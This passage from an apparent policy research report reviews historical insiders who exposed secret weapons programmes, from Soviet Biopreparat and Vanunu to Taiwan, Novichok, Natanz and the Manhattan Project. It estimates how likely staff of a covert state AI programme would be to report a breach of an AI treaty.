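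Soviet officials knew that Pasechnik could expose the programme and began preparing for questions. Hoffman (2010), in *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990*, published internal documents from these preparations. A memorandum of December 19, 1989 recorded a decision to keep blaming natural causes for the Sverdlovsk deaths. On January 5 the Foreign Ministry proposed telling the West that the accident was under investigation and exchanging some information. Defence Minister Dmitri Yazov objected five days later that this would contradict every previous Soviet denial, and the ministry withdrew the wording the next day. Two party officials complained that the deputy foreign minister responsible, Viktor Karpov, had "no right to disclose" anything about biological weapons, even though his draft had gone to only 15 people. A laboratory scientist had little hope of stopping the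 work by complaining to superiors when even a deputy minister could not raise the subject in a secret memorandum.

The British and American ambassadors delivered a joint protest in Moscow on May 14, 1990. (Leitenberg dates it to March and Davis to April, but the Soviet notes of the meeting confirm the May date.) The next day Lev Zaikov, the member of the party leadership who oversaw the arms industry, sent Gorbachev a memorandum on the programme. Hoffman describes it as highly selective, and as evidence that Soviet officials lied to each other as well as to foreigners. Two days later US Secretary of State James Baker handed a paper on the subject to Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze as they drove to a monastery outside Moscow. Shevardnadze replied that he didn't think it could be true but would check. In late July officials drafted his formal answer, which stated that the Soviet Union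 had no biological weapons, and he gave it to Baker in August.

Hoffman considers Gorbachev's role before Zaikov's memorandum unclear. Leitenberg is certain that Gorbachev knew about the illegal programme and repeatedly denied it to Western leaders, who raised it as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991. In *Mysteries of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, the historian Alex Wellerstein (2012) reports attending a talk that year at which Leitenberg said Bush had made a terrible mistake by not confronting Gorbachev over the lie. The repeated inquiries are compatible with this criticism, because a leader can raise a subject many times without imposing consequences for a false answer.

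The convention's formal remedy was a complaint to the UN Security Council, where Moscow had a veto. Under the draft AI agreement by Scher and colleagues, China or the United States could similarly block an inspection if accused.

### Visits to prepared laboratories

Under this pressure Gorbachev invited British and American experts to visit Biopreparat. The two sides then spent months negotiating the number of sites, the size of the team, recording, vaccinations and the conditions of access. Kelly writes that the delay gave the Soviet authorities time to clean the sites and prepare cover stories.

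The team visited four institutes in January 1991, choosing places Pasechnik had known well. At Obolensk, officials closed off the plague laboratories on the pretext of quarantine. When Davis borrowed a small torch in an unlit steel chamber there, one of the hosts grabbed his hand and would not let go for several minutes. Dents covered the inside of the chamber door, as if from explosions, but the hosts said workmen had made them with hammers while fitting it. At Koltsovo, technical staff admitted they were studying smallpox, and senior officials then contradicted them. At Pasechnik's old institute in Leningrad, the hosts said milling machines were for grinding salt.

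Without a defector's account, the visitors might have found some of these answers hard to challenge. They knew from the account which rooms to ask for and what the equipment was meant to do. Kelly nevertheless concedes that none of the visits produced a "smoking gun". There might be even less evidence in an AI case, since a data centre's logs can disappear overnight without leaving a physical trace such as a dented door.

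Soviet negotiators had insisted on visiting American sites in return. In December 1991 their team toured four sites, including the old weapons plant at Pine Bluff, Arkansas, where they found derelict filling lines. They claimed afterwards that the United States had kept a mothballed biological weapons capability.

### What Alibek confirmed and what remains disputed

One member of that team, Kanatjan Alibekov, drew the opposite conclusion. Alibekov, who later called himself Ken Alibek, was Biopreparat's first deputy director. He had suspected that the KGB's claims about an American programme were untrue, and the tour convinced him. By his own account, he had already tried to stop the weapons work in 1990 by drafting a decree, but somebody added a paragraph that required Biopreparat to stay ready for future production. He resigned in January 1992 and moved to the United States that October,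 the same month a new American law made it easier for former Soviet scientists to settle there.

Alibek confirmed that the programme was as large as Pasechnik had said. He knew more about the agency as a whole, which his memoir *Biohazard* describes as the hub of a network of more than forty sites in Russia and Kazakhstan. He had also been on the Soviet side during the 1991 visits, so he could tell his American questioners that the hosts had deceived the Western team. Sergei Popov, a Biopreparat researcher who had used genetic engineering to develop new kinds of weapon, also left in 1992 and later lectured about the work. Three such reports in about fifteen years is very few for an organisation of that size, although there may be others that are not public.

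Some of what Alibek said later is doubtful. He claimed that the Soviet Union had fitted biological weapons to its SS-18 intercontinental missiles. Leitenberg found no evidence of such a warhead and told the 2012 meeting that Soviet engineers had worked on one and then given up. The claim had persuaded at least one well-informed official, Davis, who treated the missile weapon as a real achievement in the Frontline interview. Leitenberg and Zilinskas had more sources by the time they wrote, so their version is safer to rely on. Alibek also talked about combining smallpox with other viruses. The programme did study this, but Davis thought it was at the very edge of what was possible. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Alibek said there was "no doubt" that Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction, though his Soviet career gave him no inside knowledge of the subject. Inspectors found no biological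 weapons there.

### Yeltsin's admission and the Trilateral Statement

The Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991. Early in 1992 Boris Yeltsin, the president of Russia, made the first real admission when he told British leaders that the programme had continued. He promised to close it and dismiss the people in charge, and in April he banned the work by decree. Alibek had not yet reached the United States, so the admission resulted more from Pasechnik's report, two years of pressure and the change of regime than from anything Alibek disclosed.

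In late August the British foreign secretary, Douglas Hurd, and Lawrence Eagleburger of the US State Department wrote privately to the Russian foreign minister. Another defector had given them information, and they feared that, despite the decree, parts of the programme were continuing without Yeltsin's knowledge. Their letter, which Urban obtained, mentioned work on a plague strain that could resist 16 antibiotics. A Russian deputy foreign minister admitted to Urban that his ministry could not find out what Biopreparat was doing: "When we speak to those people they say 'no'. So what can we do?"

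In September 1992 the three governments issued the Trilateral Statement. It said that Russia had stopped its offensive research, and it allowed visits to any non-military biological site at any time. Visits to military sites were to follow once the parties had agreed on procedures. The statement also set up working groups on scientific exchanges, the conversion of weapons plants and the disclosure of past programmes.

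The first test was a Russian inquiry into Pasechnik's old institute that November. Kelly recalls that the British and American observers asked the questions while the Russian investigators watched. The inquiry found nothing wrong. When Urban visited the next month, the new director denied that the institute had ever been directly involved in making biological weapons, although Russia had already told the United Nations otherwise. Another scientist whispered to Urban not to believe the director.

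Western teams made four more visits in October 1993 and January 1994, one of them a return to Obolensk. At the three new sites they found evidence of illegal work since 1975, including large production lines in reinforced buildings and space for filling weapons. They could not follow this evidence very far because Russia defined each site by its legal boundaries. A team inspecting one plant had no right to enter the one next to it unless it gave up another visit.

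For the return visits, Russian inspectors chose two Pfizer sites, and the drug company objected so strongly that Vice President Al Gore had to intervene. Kelly believes the industry's anger contributed to the United States' 2001 rejection of a proposed verification system for the whole convention. *Continued turbulence over BWC verification* (Rissanen, 2002) describes how that decision ended years of negotiations. Following up one insider's report may therefore have made it harder to verify other countries' compliance. AI companies, which guard their code and models closely, could react to foreign inspectors in the same way.

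In 1994 Britain and the United States gave Russia confidential accounts of their old weapons programmes. Russia's later account fell far short of what they had expected. The talks tapered off, and Washington did not answer a letter the Russian foreign minister sent in April 1996.

Davis (2014), in *The Elephant in the Room*, blames the failure on reciprocity, which he says Soviet negotiators persuaded the State Department to accept at their first meeting in 1990. Reciprocity let Russia demand access to places where it expected a refusal and then accuse the West of hiding something. Kelly agrees that reciprocity did damage but thinks it was difficult to avoid, and notes that it at least kept the process going. Pasechnik's report had given diplomats a case to pursue, but Kelly adds that the West became less and less willing to pursue it as other business with Russia took priority.

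The investigation also owed what progress it made to unusual political conditions. Kelly thinks it could not have happened before the Soviet Union's last years. Gorbachev wanted good relations with the West, and Yeltsin could blame his predecessors. A government at war with the states accusing it would have neither of these reasons to let those states' experts in.

### What stayed closed

Much of Biopreparat did change. American and European aid programmes later paid to convert its sites and those of the agriculture ministry. This gave outsiders regular access, and Leitenberg accepts that the sites turned to legitimate work. Money was one reason, since by the late 1990s Biopreparat had gone months without paying some of its scientists. But Yeltsin never kept his promise to dismiss the officials who had run the programme, and General Yuri Kalinin, who had headed Biopreparat since 1980, stayed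 until 2001.

The Defence Ministry's three main laboratories have never let in foreign inspectors. Neither Pasechnik nor Alibek had worked in this military part of the programme, and Leitenberg says that outsiders cannot tell whether offensive work continued there. Since Vladimir Putin became president, Russian officials have gone back to saying that the Soviet programme was purely defensive. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* quotes Leitenberg and Zilinskas as writing that Russia has also made it a crime to reveal information about the old offensive programme. A Russian scientist could therefore be prosecuted for describing what Yeltsin admitted in 1992.

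## What happened to other insiders who exposed weapons programmes?

Pasechnik took his report to a rival government that already suspected a breach and had a treaty to cite. Other insiders have gone to newspapers or to an ally of their own state, and one well-known disclosure came through an exile group. The consequences for the insiders and the weapons programmes varied widely, and the disclosure with the best evidence did not draw the strongest response.

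### Vanunu and the *Sunday Times*

Mordechai Vanunu was a technician at Israel's nuclear centre near Dimona, where he worked in an underground plant that separated plutonium for weapons. Before losing his job in 1985 he smuggled in a camera and took nearly 60 photographs. He carried the film abroad, and a freelance journalist he met in Australia put him in touch with the *Sunday Times* in London.

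The newspaper brought him to Britain in September 1986 and asked Frank Barnaby, a physicist who had worked on British nuclear weapons, to question him. Checking the story took weeks, which gave Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, time to reach him. An agent posing as an American tourist persuaded him to fly to Rome with her on September 30. Other agents drugged him there and took him to Israel by sea. The *Sunday Times* published his account on October 5, when he was already a prisoner.

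An Israeli court tried Mordechai Vanunu in secret, convicted him of treason and espionage in 1988 and sentenced him to 18 years in prison. He spent more than 11 of them in solitary confinement. Vanunu had gone to the British press rather than an enemy government, but that distinction matters little under Israeli law. A person can be guilty of assisting the enemy by passing on information knowing it may reach the enemy, even in peacetime. After Vanunu's release in 2004, the authorities barred him from leaving Israel or speaking to foreigners without permission, and courts jailed him again for breaking these rules.

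Experts who studied the photographs concluded that Israel had a much larger arsenal than most outsiders had assumed, perhaps 100 to 200 weapons. A 2025 ProPublica investigation puts the number at more than 90, so the earlier figure was probably too high. The experts had calculated it from Vanunu's description of the plant's plutonium output, but he could not tell them how many weapons Israel had built.

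Israel did not change its policy and still does not publicly acknowledge the arsenal. It had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which all but five members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons, so Vanunu had exposed no breach of it. International inspectors had no right to enter the plant. Norway had a narrower claim, because it had sold Israel heavy water, which some reactors use, on a promise of peaceful use. Norway asked to check what had happened to the heavy water, Israel refused, and in 1990 they agreed that Israel would sell about half of it back.

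The United States had far more influence over Israel, to which it gave about $3 billion a year in aid. But historians have found that President Richard Nixon privately accepted Israel's undeclared arsenal in 1969, on the understanding that Israel would keep quiet about it. American officials learned little from Vanunu's photographs that they wanted to act on.

### Chang Hsien-yi and the Taiwanese bomb

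Taiwan began working towards nuclear weapons after China tested its first bomb in 1964. It signed the NPT in 1968 but continued the programme under the cover of civilian research. The programme depended on a research reactor from Canada, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Taiwan's Former Nuclear Weapons Program*. Cheung's *How a CIA informant stopped Taiwan from developing nuclear weapons* explains that Taiwanese leaders wanted to be able to build bombs quickly, not to stockpile them, so most of the equipment could have a plausible civilian purpose.

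American officials had suspected for years that Taiwan was seeking a nuclear bomb. *U.S. Opposed Taiwanese Bomb during 1970s* (Burr, 2007) shows from declassified documents that they secretly confronted Taipei in 1976, 1977 and 1978. Taiwan gave assurances and then kept looking for ways around them. Burr calls it a dependent ally that still tried hard to resist, so its dependence on the United States was not enough to stop the programme.

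Colonel Chang Hsien-yi supplied much of the missing information. He had led work on computer codes that simulated nuclear explosions, and became deputy director of the institute that ran the programme. He turned the CIA down when it first approached him, around 1970, while he was studying in Tennessee. He agreed to talk on another trip to the United States in 1980, took a lie-detector test and became a regular informant in 1984. Every few months he met a case officer in safe houses around Taipei, where he answered questions about recent projects, photographed documents and confirmed or corrected what the Americans had heard elsewhere.

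In the BBC's *The man who helped prevent a nuclear crisis*, Chang says he began to doubt the programme after the Chernobyl reactor accident in 1986. He had started informing two years earlier, so the accident can't explain why he started, though it may explain why he continued. He also feared that ambitious politicians would use the weapons to try to retake mainland China. The most important reason he gives is that the Americans went to great lengths to assure him they would keep him safe.

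They kept that promise in January 1988. Chang sent his wife and three children to Japan, telling them it was a holiday, and the next day flew to the United States on a false passport from the CIA. His wife learned what he had done from a letter that a stranger handed her in Tokyo. According to The Diplomat's *Taiwan's 20th Century Brush With a Nuclear Capability* (2019), the United States got him out because using his information could have revealed him as the source. A treaty body could not give a false passport to an insider in the same danger.

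Taiwan's president, Chiang Ching-kuo, died a few days after Chang left. The Reagan administration pressed his successor, Lee Teng-hui, to end the programme, and Taiwan agreed within a month. By late March it had shut the reactor. It had also stopped building a secret plant that could have extracted plutonium from used fuel, the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1988) reported. The plant would have broken Taiwan's promises to the United States. American specialists dismantled plutonium equipment and supervised the removal of heavy water and used fuel. According to the BBC, Taiwan had been a year or two from completing a bomb.

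Chang denies reports that he fled with documents. He told the BBC that the Americans already had all the evidence and needed him to corroborate it. But David Albright, a proliferation expert who has written a history of the programme, told Cheung that Chang made sure the United States had evidence Taiwan could not deny. Both accounts may be right, since much of that evidence had come from Chang while he was still in his job.

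Once its denials stopped working, Taiwan could hardly refuse the American demand to dismantle its programme. It had lost its seat at the United Nations in 1971 and formal American recognition in 1979, and it faced a much stronger China that claimed its territory. It bought its weapons from the United States, which also supplied fuel for its power reactors. Losing this support over a bomb could have left Taiwan less safe. Compliance was also easy to check, because the United States could send its own people to take the equipment apart.

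Nobody has that much leverage over the United States or China. Such pressure might work on a smaller country that relied on a powerful ally for defence and AI chips. Even then, its government could hand over the chips and keep a copy of the trained model.

Taiwan's warrant for Chang's arrest expired in 2000, but he has never gone back. Critics there argue he took away a deterrent the island may yet need. Wang Ting-yu, a senior legislator from a party that officially opposes nuclear weapons, told the BBC that such a betrayal "cannot be forgiven". Albright, however, thinks the bomb would have made a Chinese attack more likely. Neither side can settle the question, because the war they are arguing about has not happened.

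### Mirzayanov and the Novichok agents

Vil Mirzayanov was a chemist at the Moscow institute that developed the Soviet Union's newest nerve agents, now called Novichok. He ran the department that kept foreign spies from detecting the work. This meant measuring the traces that escaped into the surrounding air and water, and he found levels far above the safe limit. He also came to believe that the government was preparing to cheat on the Chemical Weapons Convention, then under negotiation in Geneva. Some Novichok agents were binary weapons, made by mixing two less dangerous chemicals shortly before use, and a factory could pass those chemicals off as agricultural products.

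Mirzayanov's first newspaper article, in October 1991, attracted little notice abroad, though the institute dismissed him a few months later. In September 1992 he and another chemist, Lev Fyodorov, published a longer account in *Moscow News*, and Mirzayanov spoke to the *Baltimore Sun*. He described the programme without publishing the formulas. Security officers arrested him that October and held him for less than two weeks. Prosecutors charged him with revealing state secrets but did not charge Fyodorov, who had not worked on the secret programme.

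The trial opened behind closed doors in January 1994. Mirzayanov refused to take part, and the judge sent him back to jail for several weeks. Scientists and human rights groups abroad campaigned for him, and the American ambassador in Moscow, Thomas Pickering, publicly criticised the prosecution. The case was also legally weak because it relied on unpublished secrecy rules, which Russia's new constitution did not allow courts to apply. Prosecutors dropped the case in March 1994, and Mirzayanov later moved to the United States.

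Few insiders could count on such an outcome. Russia in 1994 wanted Western money and goodwill, and it had a press that could report on the case. A Russian chemist who gave the same interview to an American newspaper today would risk a treason charge under Article 275. Like the *Weltbühne* trial in Germany, the prosecution also ended up verifying the disclosure, because experts called to show that Mirzayanov had revealed real secrets confirmed that the weapons existed.

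His disclosure did not change the treaty. Negotiators had finished the text about two weeks before the *Moscow News* article, after more than a decade of talks. States began signing it in January 1993, so Russia had not yet joined when he accused it of planning to evade the convention. The convention bans every toxic chemical that a state intends to use as a weapon, so it covered Novichok agents from the day it took effect in 1997. But governments must declare, and inspectors routinely check, only the chemicals on its schedules, which left these agents out.

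Mirzayanov published chemical structures in a 2008 memoir, but the schedules did not change. A leaked cable shows that in 2009 the State Department told American diplomats to avoid discussing the book. Western governments had some reason for caution, since adding the structures to a public list could help others make the weapons. Attitudes changed after March 2018, when attackers used a Novichok agent against the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in Salisbury, England. The convention's members agreed in 2019 to add the agents, and the change took effect in June 2020, nearly 28 years after the *Moscow News* article.

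An AI treaty with a fixed list of forbidden training methods could have the same weakness. An insider might reveal a new method that went against the treaty's general purpose but was not on the list, and the parties might hesitate to add it because a precise description would teach others how to use it.

### Who revealed Natanz?

In August 2002 the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exile group, announced that Iran was building secret nuclear sites at Natanz and Arak. The group was the political arm of the Mujahedin-e Khalq, an armed opposition movement that the United States then listed as a terrorist organisation. The group said its information came from sources inside Iran. John Negroponte, a former US director of national intelligence, later told the broadcaster PBS that opponents of the regime inside the country had revealed the nuclear activities.

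The arms-control scholar Jeffrey Lewis disputes this in Arms Control Wonk's *NCRI Did Not Discover Natanz* (2006). He relies on the journalist Mark Hibbs, who reported in December 2002 that American analysts had suspected the sites for about a year, based on satellite images and purchase records. Hibbs also reported that around mid-2002 the United States had given the sites' coordinates to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks compliance with the NPT. Lewis thinks somebody then leaked the information to the exiles. In *NCRI Still Didn't Discover Natanz* (2007), he adds that the exiles got the purpose of Natanz wrong. They called it a fuel production plant, but Iran was building it to enrich uranium, a process that can make either reactor fuel or material for a bomb.

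Others think the leak came from Israel. The Christian Science Monitor's *Revelations from inside Iran* describes this as a widespread belief. ProPublica, which interviewed ten current and former Israeli intelligence officials, reports that Mossad discovered the plant in 2000 and tipped off the exiles, though the officials had an interest in taking credit. A board record from the IAEA (2003) is hard to reconcile with the earlier American briefing, because it dates the arrival of the information to September 2002, after the press conference. The agency may have preferred not to mention a confidential briefing, or Hibbs's sources may have exaggerated how much the briefing contained.

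The insider, if there was one, may not have been Iranian. Lewis points to a report that American intelligence had recruited Urs Tinner, a Swiss engineer in the smuggling network of the Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan, which had supplied Iran's enrichment programme. A supplier who knows what a customer has bought can be a useful source without seeing the secret site. But no public evidence shows that Tinner identified Natanz, so the disclosure cannot safely be counted as a success for whistleblowing.

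The inspections that followed are much better documented. The IAEA's director general asked Iran about the two sites in September 2002 and arranged to visit in October, but Iran did not receive him until February 21, 2003. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT safeguards agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2003) records that Iranian officials then declared two plants at Natanz for the first time. The smaller plant already had more than 100 of its roughly 1,000 planned centrifuge casings, the outer shells of the machines that enrich uranium. The larger was to hold over 50,000 centrifuges. The delay mattered little because neither plant had started operating.

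The violations that the agency recorded concerned unreported uranium, not the secret construction. Under the rules then in force, Iran did not have to supply design information until 180 days before it brought nuclear material into a new plant, and it did not have to declare a heavy-water plant such as the one at Arak at all. But once inspectors had a reason to ask questions, Iran admitted that it had imported about 1.8 tonnes of uranium compounds in 1991 without reporting them and had turned some of the material into metal. These were breaches, and so was its failure to declare where it had stored and processed the uranium. An engineer who reports an undeclared data centre could likewise be wrong about whether the site is illegal and still lead inspectors to a violation somewhere else.

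Iran also said it had developed its centrifuges without testing them on uranium. It at first refused to let inspectors into Kalaye Electric, a workshop in Tehran, then let them into part of it in March and all of it in May. Iran had renovated the workshop by the time inspectors took samples in August, but the samples still contained particles of enriched uranium. In October, Iran admitted that it had tested centrifuges on uranium.

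The IAEA's board reported Iran to the UN Security Council in February 2006, and the council later adopted six resolutions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program*. Iran continued to enrich uranium. In February 2003 it had agreed to declare new plants as soon as it decided to build them, but in 2007 it announced a return to the earlier rule. In 2009 President Barack Obama revealed another hidden enrichment plant, inside a mountain at Fordo.

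Breaking Defense's *Iran's air defenses around nuclear site more brittle than expected* (2025) notes that Israel bombed Iranian nuclear sites, including Natanz, in June 2025. Israel would have known Natanz's location without the exiles' announcement. Still, an insider who tells inspectors where a secret site is cannot know who will later use that information or for what purpose.

### What made the difference

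| Case | Access and evidence | Channel | Insider's fate | Effect on the programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanunu, Israel, 1986 | Technician; nearly 60 photographs | Newspaper | Abduction and 18 years in prison | No visible change |
| Chang, Taiwan, 1988 | Deputy director; testimony and photographed documents | CIA | Escape to the US; arrest warrant until 2000 | Closure under American pressure |
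| Mirzayanov, Russia, 1992 | Head of a department; his own account | Newspapers | Dismissal and two spells in jail; case dropped in 1994 | Publicity, but no change to the treaty's schedules until 2020 |
| Natanz and Arak, Iran, 2002 | Source unknown; locations correct, purpose of Natanz wrong | Exile group | Unknown | Inspections and UN resolutions, but enrichment continued |

Countries' legal commitments explain these results better than the quality of the evidence does. Vanunu's photographs from inside the plant changed nothing, while the exiles set off years of inspections even though they misdescribed Natanz. Taiwan and Iran had both accepted limits on their nuclear work, so other governments could demand specific things from them. Israel had not, and Russia had not yet joined the convention that Mirzayanov was worried about.

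But a promise helps only if someone with influence wants to enforce it. The United States was the main protector of both Israel and Taiwan. It used its position against Taiwan's programme because it feared that a Taiwanese bomb would provoke China, but it had accepted Israel's bomb years before Vanunu spoke. An insider choosing where to send a report therefore has to judge what the recipient wants as well as how well it can keep a secret. So few cases cannot prove a rule, and timing also mattered, since Taiwan's new president had been in office for only days when the Americans approached him.

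When an insider's report did change policy, it usually confirmed what foreign governments already suspected. This was true of Pasechnik's report and of the Taiwan case, since the Americans had been watching Taiwan since the 1970s. An AI insider may have to prompt an investigation when no government suspects a violation. These cases give little reason to expect governments to act on an insider's word alone.

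The cases are also a biased sample. Historians can study only programmes that somebody eventually found and insiders whose names became public. Insiders whom the security police caught before they could report anything are mostly missing, and ProPublica notes that Iran summarily executes people it catches spying. Some of the most successful agents must also be missing. Chang's name came out because he had to flee, and he might still be unknown if the Americans had been able to use his information without exposing him.

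Iran kept a great deal hidden despite being one of the most closely inspected countries in the world. In 2018, Israeli agents broke into a Tehran warehouse and took more than 1,000 pounds of nuclear records. According to the Wisconsin Project's *Iran's Atomic Archive*, the records contained new information about Iran's past weapons work. Many people must have known what was in them, but there is no public record of any of those people trying to tell the inspectors.

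## How likely is it that someone in a covert AI programme would report it?

Nobody has reliably measured how often insiders expose secret state programmes, but a short formula shows what the answer depends on. Suppose that N people know about a covert AI programme and that each has the same small chance, p, of reporting it in any one year. The chance that one of them stays silent for t years is about exp(−pt), so the chance that all of them do is exp(−Npt). The chance of at least one report is therefore:

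1 − exp(−Npt)

Npt is the expected number of reports. If it is 0.1, the chance of at least one report is just under 10%; if it is 1, the chance is 63%; and if it is 3, the chance is 95%. A government can lower the chance by telling fewer people (N), finishing sooner (t) or frightening its staff out of reporting (p). The formula gives only the chance that somebody sends a report, which may still go astray or not be believed.

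It is possible to make a reasonable guess at N and t for an AI programme, but p is much harder.

### Grimes's leak rate

David Robert Grimes, a physicist at the University of Oxford, tried to estimate p in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (2016). He wanted to test popular conspiracy theories, such as the claim that NASA faked the moon landings, by asking how long so many people could have kept quiet.

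The estimate came from three American secrets that insiders eventually exposed. These were the National Security Agency's mass surveillance, which Edward Snowden revealed in 2013, the Tuskegee study, in which government doctors left hundreds of Black men with syphilis untreated, and faulty forensic work at the FBI's laboratory. For each case, Grimes took the number of people who might have known and the time the secret had lasted, and calculated the p that would give an even chance of exposure by then. The surveillance programme, with 30,000 people over six years, gave about 4 in a million. The FBI laboratory, with 500 people over six years, gave about 2.5 in 10,000, 60 times higher. Grimes used the lower figure because it favours the conspirators. At that rate, about 2,500 people could keep a secret for five years with only a 5% risk of exposure.

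Critics soon found a mistake in the mathematics. In the first version, the probability that a plot had been exposed could fall over time as the plotters died, which is impossible because an exposed plot stays exposed. Grimes published a correction. The formula also, oddly, allows no more than one leak a year on average, however many people know. A moon hoax involving 411,000 people would therefore take 3.7 years to reach a 95% chance of exposure, compared with 1.8 years under the simpler formula above. For a programme of a few hundred people, the two formulas give nearly the same results.

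The choice of cases matters more. The 30,000 people were the agency's whole workforce, and most of them had probably never heard of the programme. The Tuskegee doctors published results in medical journals, so their study was hardly secret. All three cases are also in the sample because somebody exposed them, which raises the estimate of p.

The record of weapons programmes has the same bias, but *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) gives reasons to think there have been few well-kept nuclear secrets. One is that new leaders sometimes reveal old secrets. In 1993, for example, President F. W. de Klerk announced that South Africa had built six nuclear bombs and dismantled them. Such announcements leave fewer programmes hidden, but they do not show that insiders are likely to report one.

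### What one Soviet defector implies

The Soviet biological weapons programme resembles a covert AI programme more closely than Grimes's cases do. Biopreparat, its supposedly civilian agency, had about 30,000 staff and had existed for 15.5 years when Vladimir Pasechnik defected in October 1989 and revealed the programme. One such defector in 465,000 person-years puts p, the chance that a given person reports the programme in a given year, at about 2 in a million. At that rate, a covert AI programme that employed 500 people for three years (1,500 person-years) would have about a 0.3% chance of being reported.

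Most of Biopreparat's staff could not have revealed much, however, because they did not know what the agency was for. If only 1,000 employees understood its purpose, p rises to about 6 in 100,000. The chance that one of the 500 AI staff would report is then about 9%.

The 0.3% and 9% estimates differ in how many of the AI programme's 500 staff they assume understand what they are working on. The lower estimate assumes that staff know as little as Biopreparat's did, which would mean only about 17 understand, while the higher one assumes that all 500 do. The higher figure seems more realistic for researchers, since a person training a very large model can hardly mistake it for something else. But that person may not know whether the government has declared the training run, and so may see nothing to report.

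A single case also gives only a very rough estimate of the rate. The first defector came after 15.5 years, and the 95% confidence interval for the rate runs from a fortieth of the estimate to nearly four times it. For 500 fully informed people, that puts the chance of a report between 0.2% and 30%. Adding Ken Alibek and Sergei Popov, who both left in 1992, makes three defectors in about 18.5 years and raises the estimated chance to 22%. But the Soviet Union had already collapsed when they left, so their decisions are a poor guide to what people do under a government with a working security service.

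The formula also assumes that people decide independently, but colleagues answer to the same security officers, hear the same propaganda and see what happens to the first person caught. If the expected number of reports is two, the formula gives an 86% chance of at least one. But if everyone in half of all such programmes is too frightened to report, and staff in the other half report at twice the average rate, the expected number is still two while the chance of at least one report falls to 49%. Adding more staff could never raise that chance above 50%. Shared experience can also make people bolder, since an accident or scandal might persuade several of them to speak in the same week.

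### The Manhattan Project

The wartime American atomic bomb project produced more disclosures than we would expect from these rates. According to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?*, it employed nearly 129,000 people at its peak, including construction workers and administrators. Very few of them knew what they were making. In August 1945 *Life* magazine guessed that a few dozen people had understood the whole project and that perhaps a thousand more had known it involved atoms.

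The Manhattan Project's internal history records investigations of more than 1,500 cases of loose talk or leaked information from September 1943 onwards. That is roughly six a year for every thousand staff, thousands of times the rate at which Biopreparat's staff defected. But most cases were careless rather than deliberate, and they revealed little. In March 1944 a columnist for the *Cleveland Press* described a secret city in New Mexico under J. Robert Oppenheimer but could only guess at what the scientists there were doing. A foreign intelligence service that collects small leaks like these may learn of a covert AI programme before any whistleblower comes forward.

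The serious disclosures from the Manhattan Project went to Moscow. Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist and communist who had fled to Britain from the Nazis, gave the Soviet Union the design of the plutonium bomb while working on it at Los Alamos. Theodore Hall, a 19-year-old communist, approached a Soviet representative in New York in 1944 and supplied much of the same information. Hall argued that other countries would have the weapon anyway and that the Soviet Union ought to know about it. The first Soviet bomb was a copy of the American one. At least four other people inside the project spied for Moscow: David Greenglass, George Koval, Russell McNutt and Oscar Seborer.

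Six spies among the Manhattan Project's 129,000 people over three years give a p of about 1.6 in 100,000 per year. Among the thousand or so who knew that the work involved atoms, the rate is 2 in 1,000 per year, which would make a report from a 500-person AI programme almost certain. Some of the six may not have been in that group, so the higher figure is probably too high. But people did disclose a highly secret programme in wartime, and American counterintelligence failed to stop them. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, cited this case in 2005 when they called human sources the surest way to find a hidden store of nuclear weapons or material.

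Fuchs and Hall differ from someone reporting a treaty violation because they were helping a wartime ally that they admired. In 1944 the Soviet Union was fighting Germany alongside the United States and Britain. Fuchs received only 14 years in prison in 1950, the maximum for passing secrets to a state that was an ally at the time, and prosecutors never charged Hall. An AI engineer who reports to a treaty body in which the enemy has a seat is helping a state that may be bombing the engineer's own city, and that the engineer probably doesn't admire.

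The Manhattan Project scientists Joseph Rotblat and Leo Szilard had objections closer to a whistleblower's, but neither took them to the press or to a foreign government during the war. Rotblat concluded in late 1944 that Germany was not going to build a bomb, left Los Alamos and kept his reasons to himself. In July 1945 Szilard collected about 70 signatures on a petition against using the bomb on Japan without first giving it a chance to surrender. He sent the petition through official channels, and it never reached President Truman. The Manhattan Project is good evidence that a rival power can recruit sympathisers, but it is weak evidence that troubled employees will report a covert programme.

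### Who would know about a covert AI programme

Published credits give a rough idea of how many people it takes to build a large model. Baker and colleagues counted the names in three technical papers. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, 85 of them core contributors, and did not include staff at Microsoft, which supplied the computing infrastructure. Meta listed 529 for Llama 3, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for its first Gemini models. The companies defined "contributor" differently, and the lists probably leave out many people who could notice a violation, such as those who built the data centres.

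The number of people who would know about a violation depends on how the state cheats. A false statement about a declared training run could involve only the researchers on that run, the officials who ordered the deception and any specialists who fooled the monitoring equipment. A secret run on a declared cluster would also involve the people who manage the cluster. A hidden data centre would involve the most people, including construction workers, power and chip suppliers, installers and the staff who handle contracts. Baker and colleagues list all these groups as potential whistleblowers. But an electrician who knows that a warehouse uses far too much power has less to report than a researcher who knows what the machines inside are doing. The average chance that someone who knows would report it is therefore often lower when more people know.

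A few specialists may deserve more attention than the many other people involved. A state would probably need experts in attacking hardware to get around security features built into chips. One academic told Baker and colleagues that the United States had only 100 to 200 researchers in hardware security, including graduate students, and that the handful of leading groups all knew each other. A treaty body could contact most of these researchers in advance. An interviewee from the chip industry said that many people inside a manufacturer would normally learn of a change to an existing design, because it needs several approvals and leaves a paper trail.

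The wider pool a state would have to recruit from is also limited. Scher repeats the estimates in the draft agreement he helped write, which range from thousands of people, if only technical researchers at the leading AI companies count, to tens of millions, if every software engineer does, with tens of thousands as a reasonable figure. These are people an inspectorate might want to watch, so they should not go into the formula as N. But the inspectorate could learn something from their absence. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov guessed that the Americans were working on a bomb because their leading physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission.

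The table applies the different rates to programmes of three sizes, each lasting three years, on the assumption that all staff are as well placed to report as the people each estimate of p is based on.

| Source of the rate | Yearly p | 50 people | 500 people | 1,250 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One defector among all Biopreparat staff | 2 in a million | 0.03% | 0.3% | 0.8% |
| Grimes's lowest rate | 4 in a million | 0.06% | 0.6% | 1.5% |
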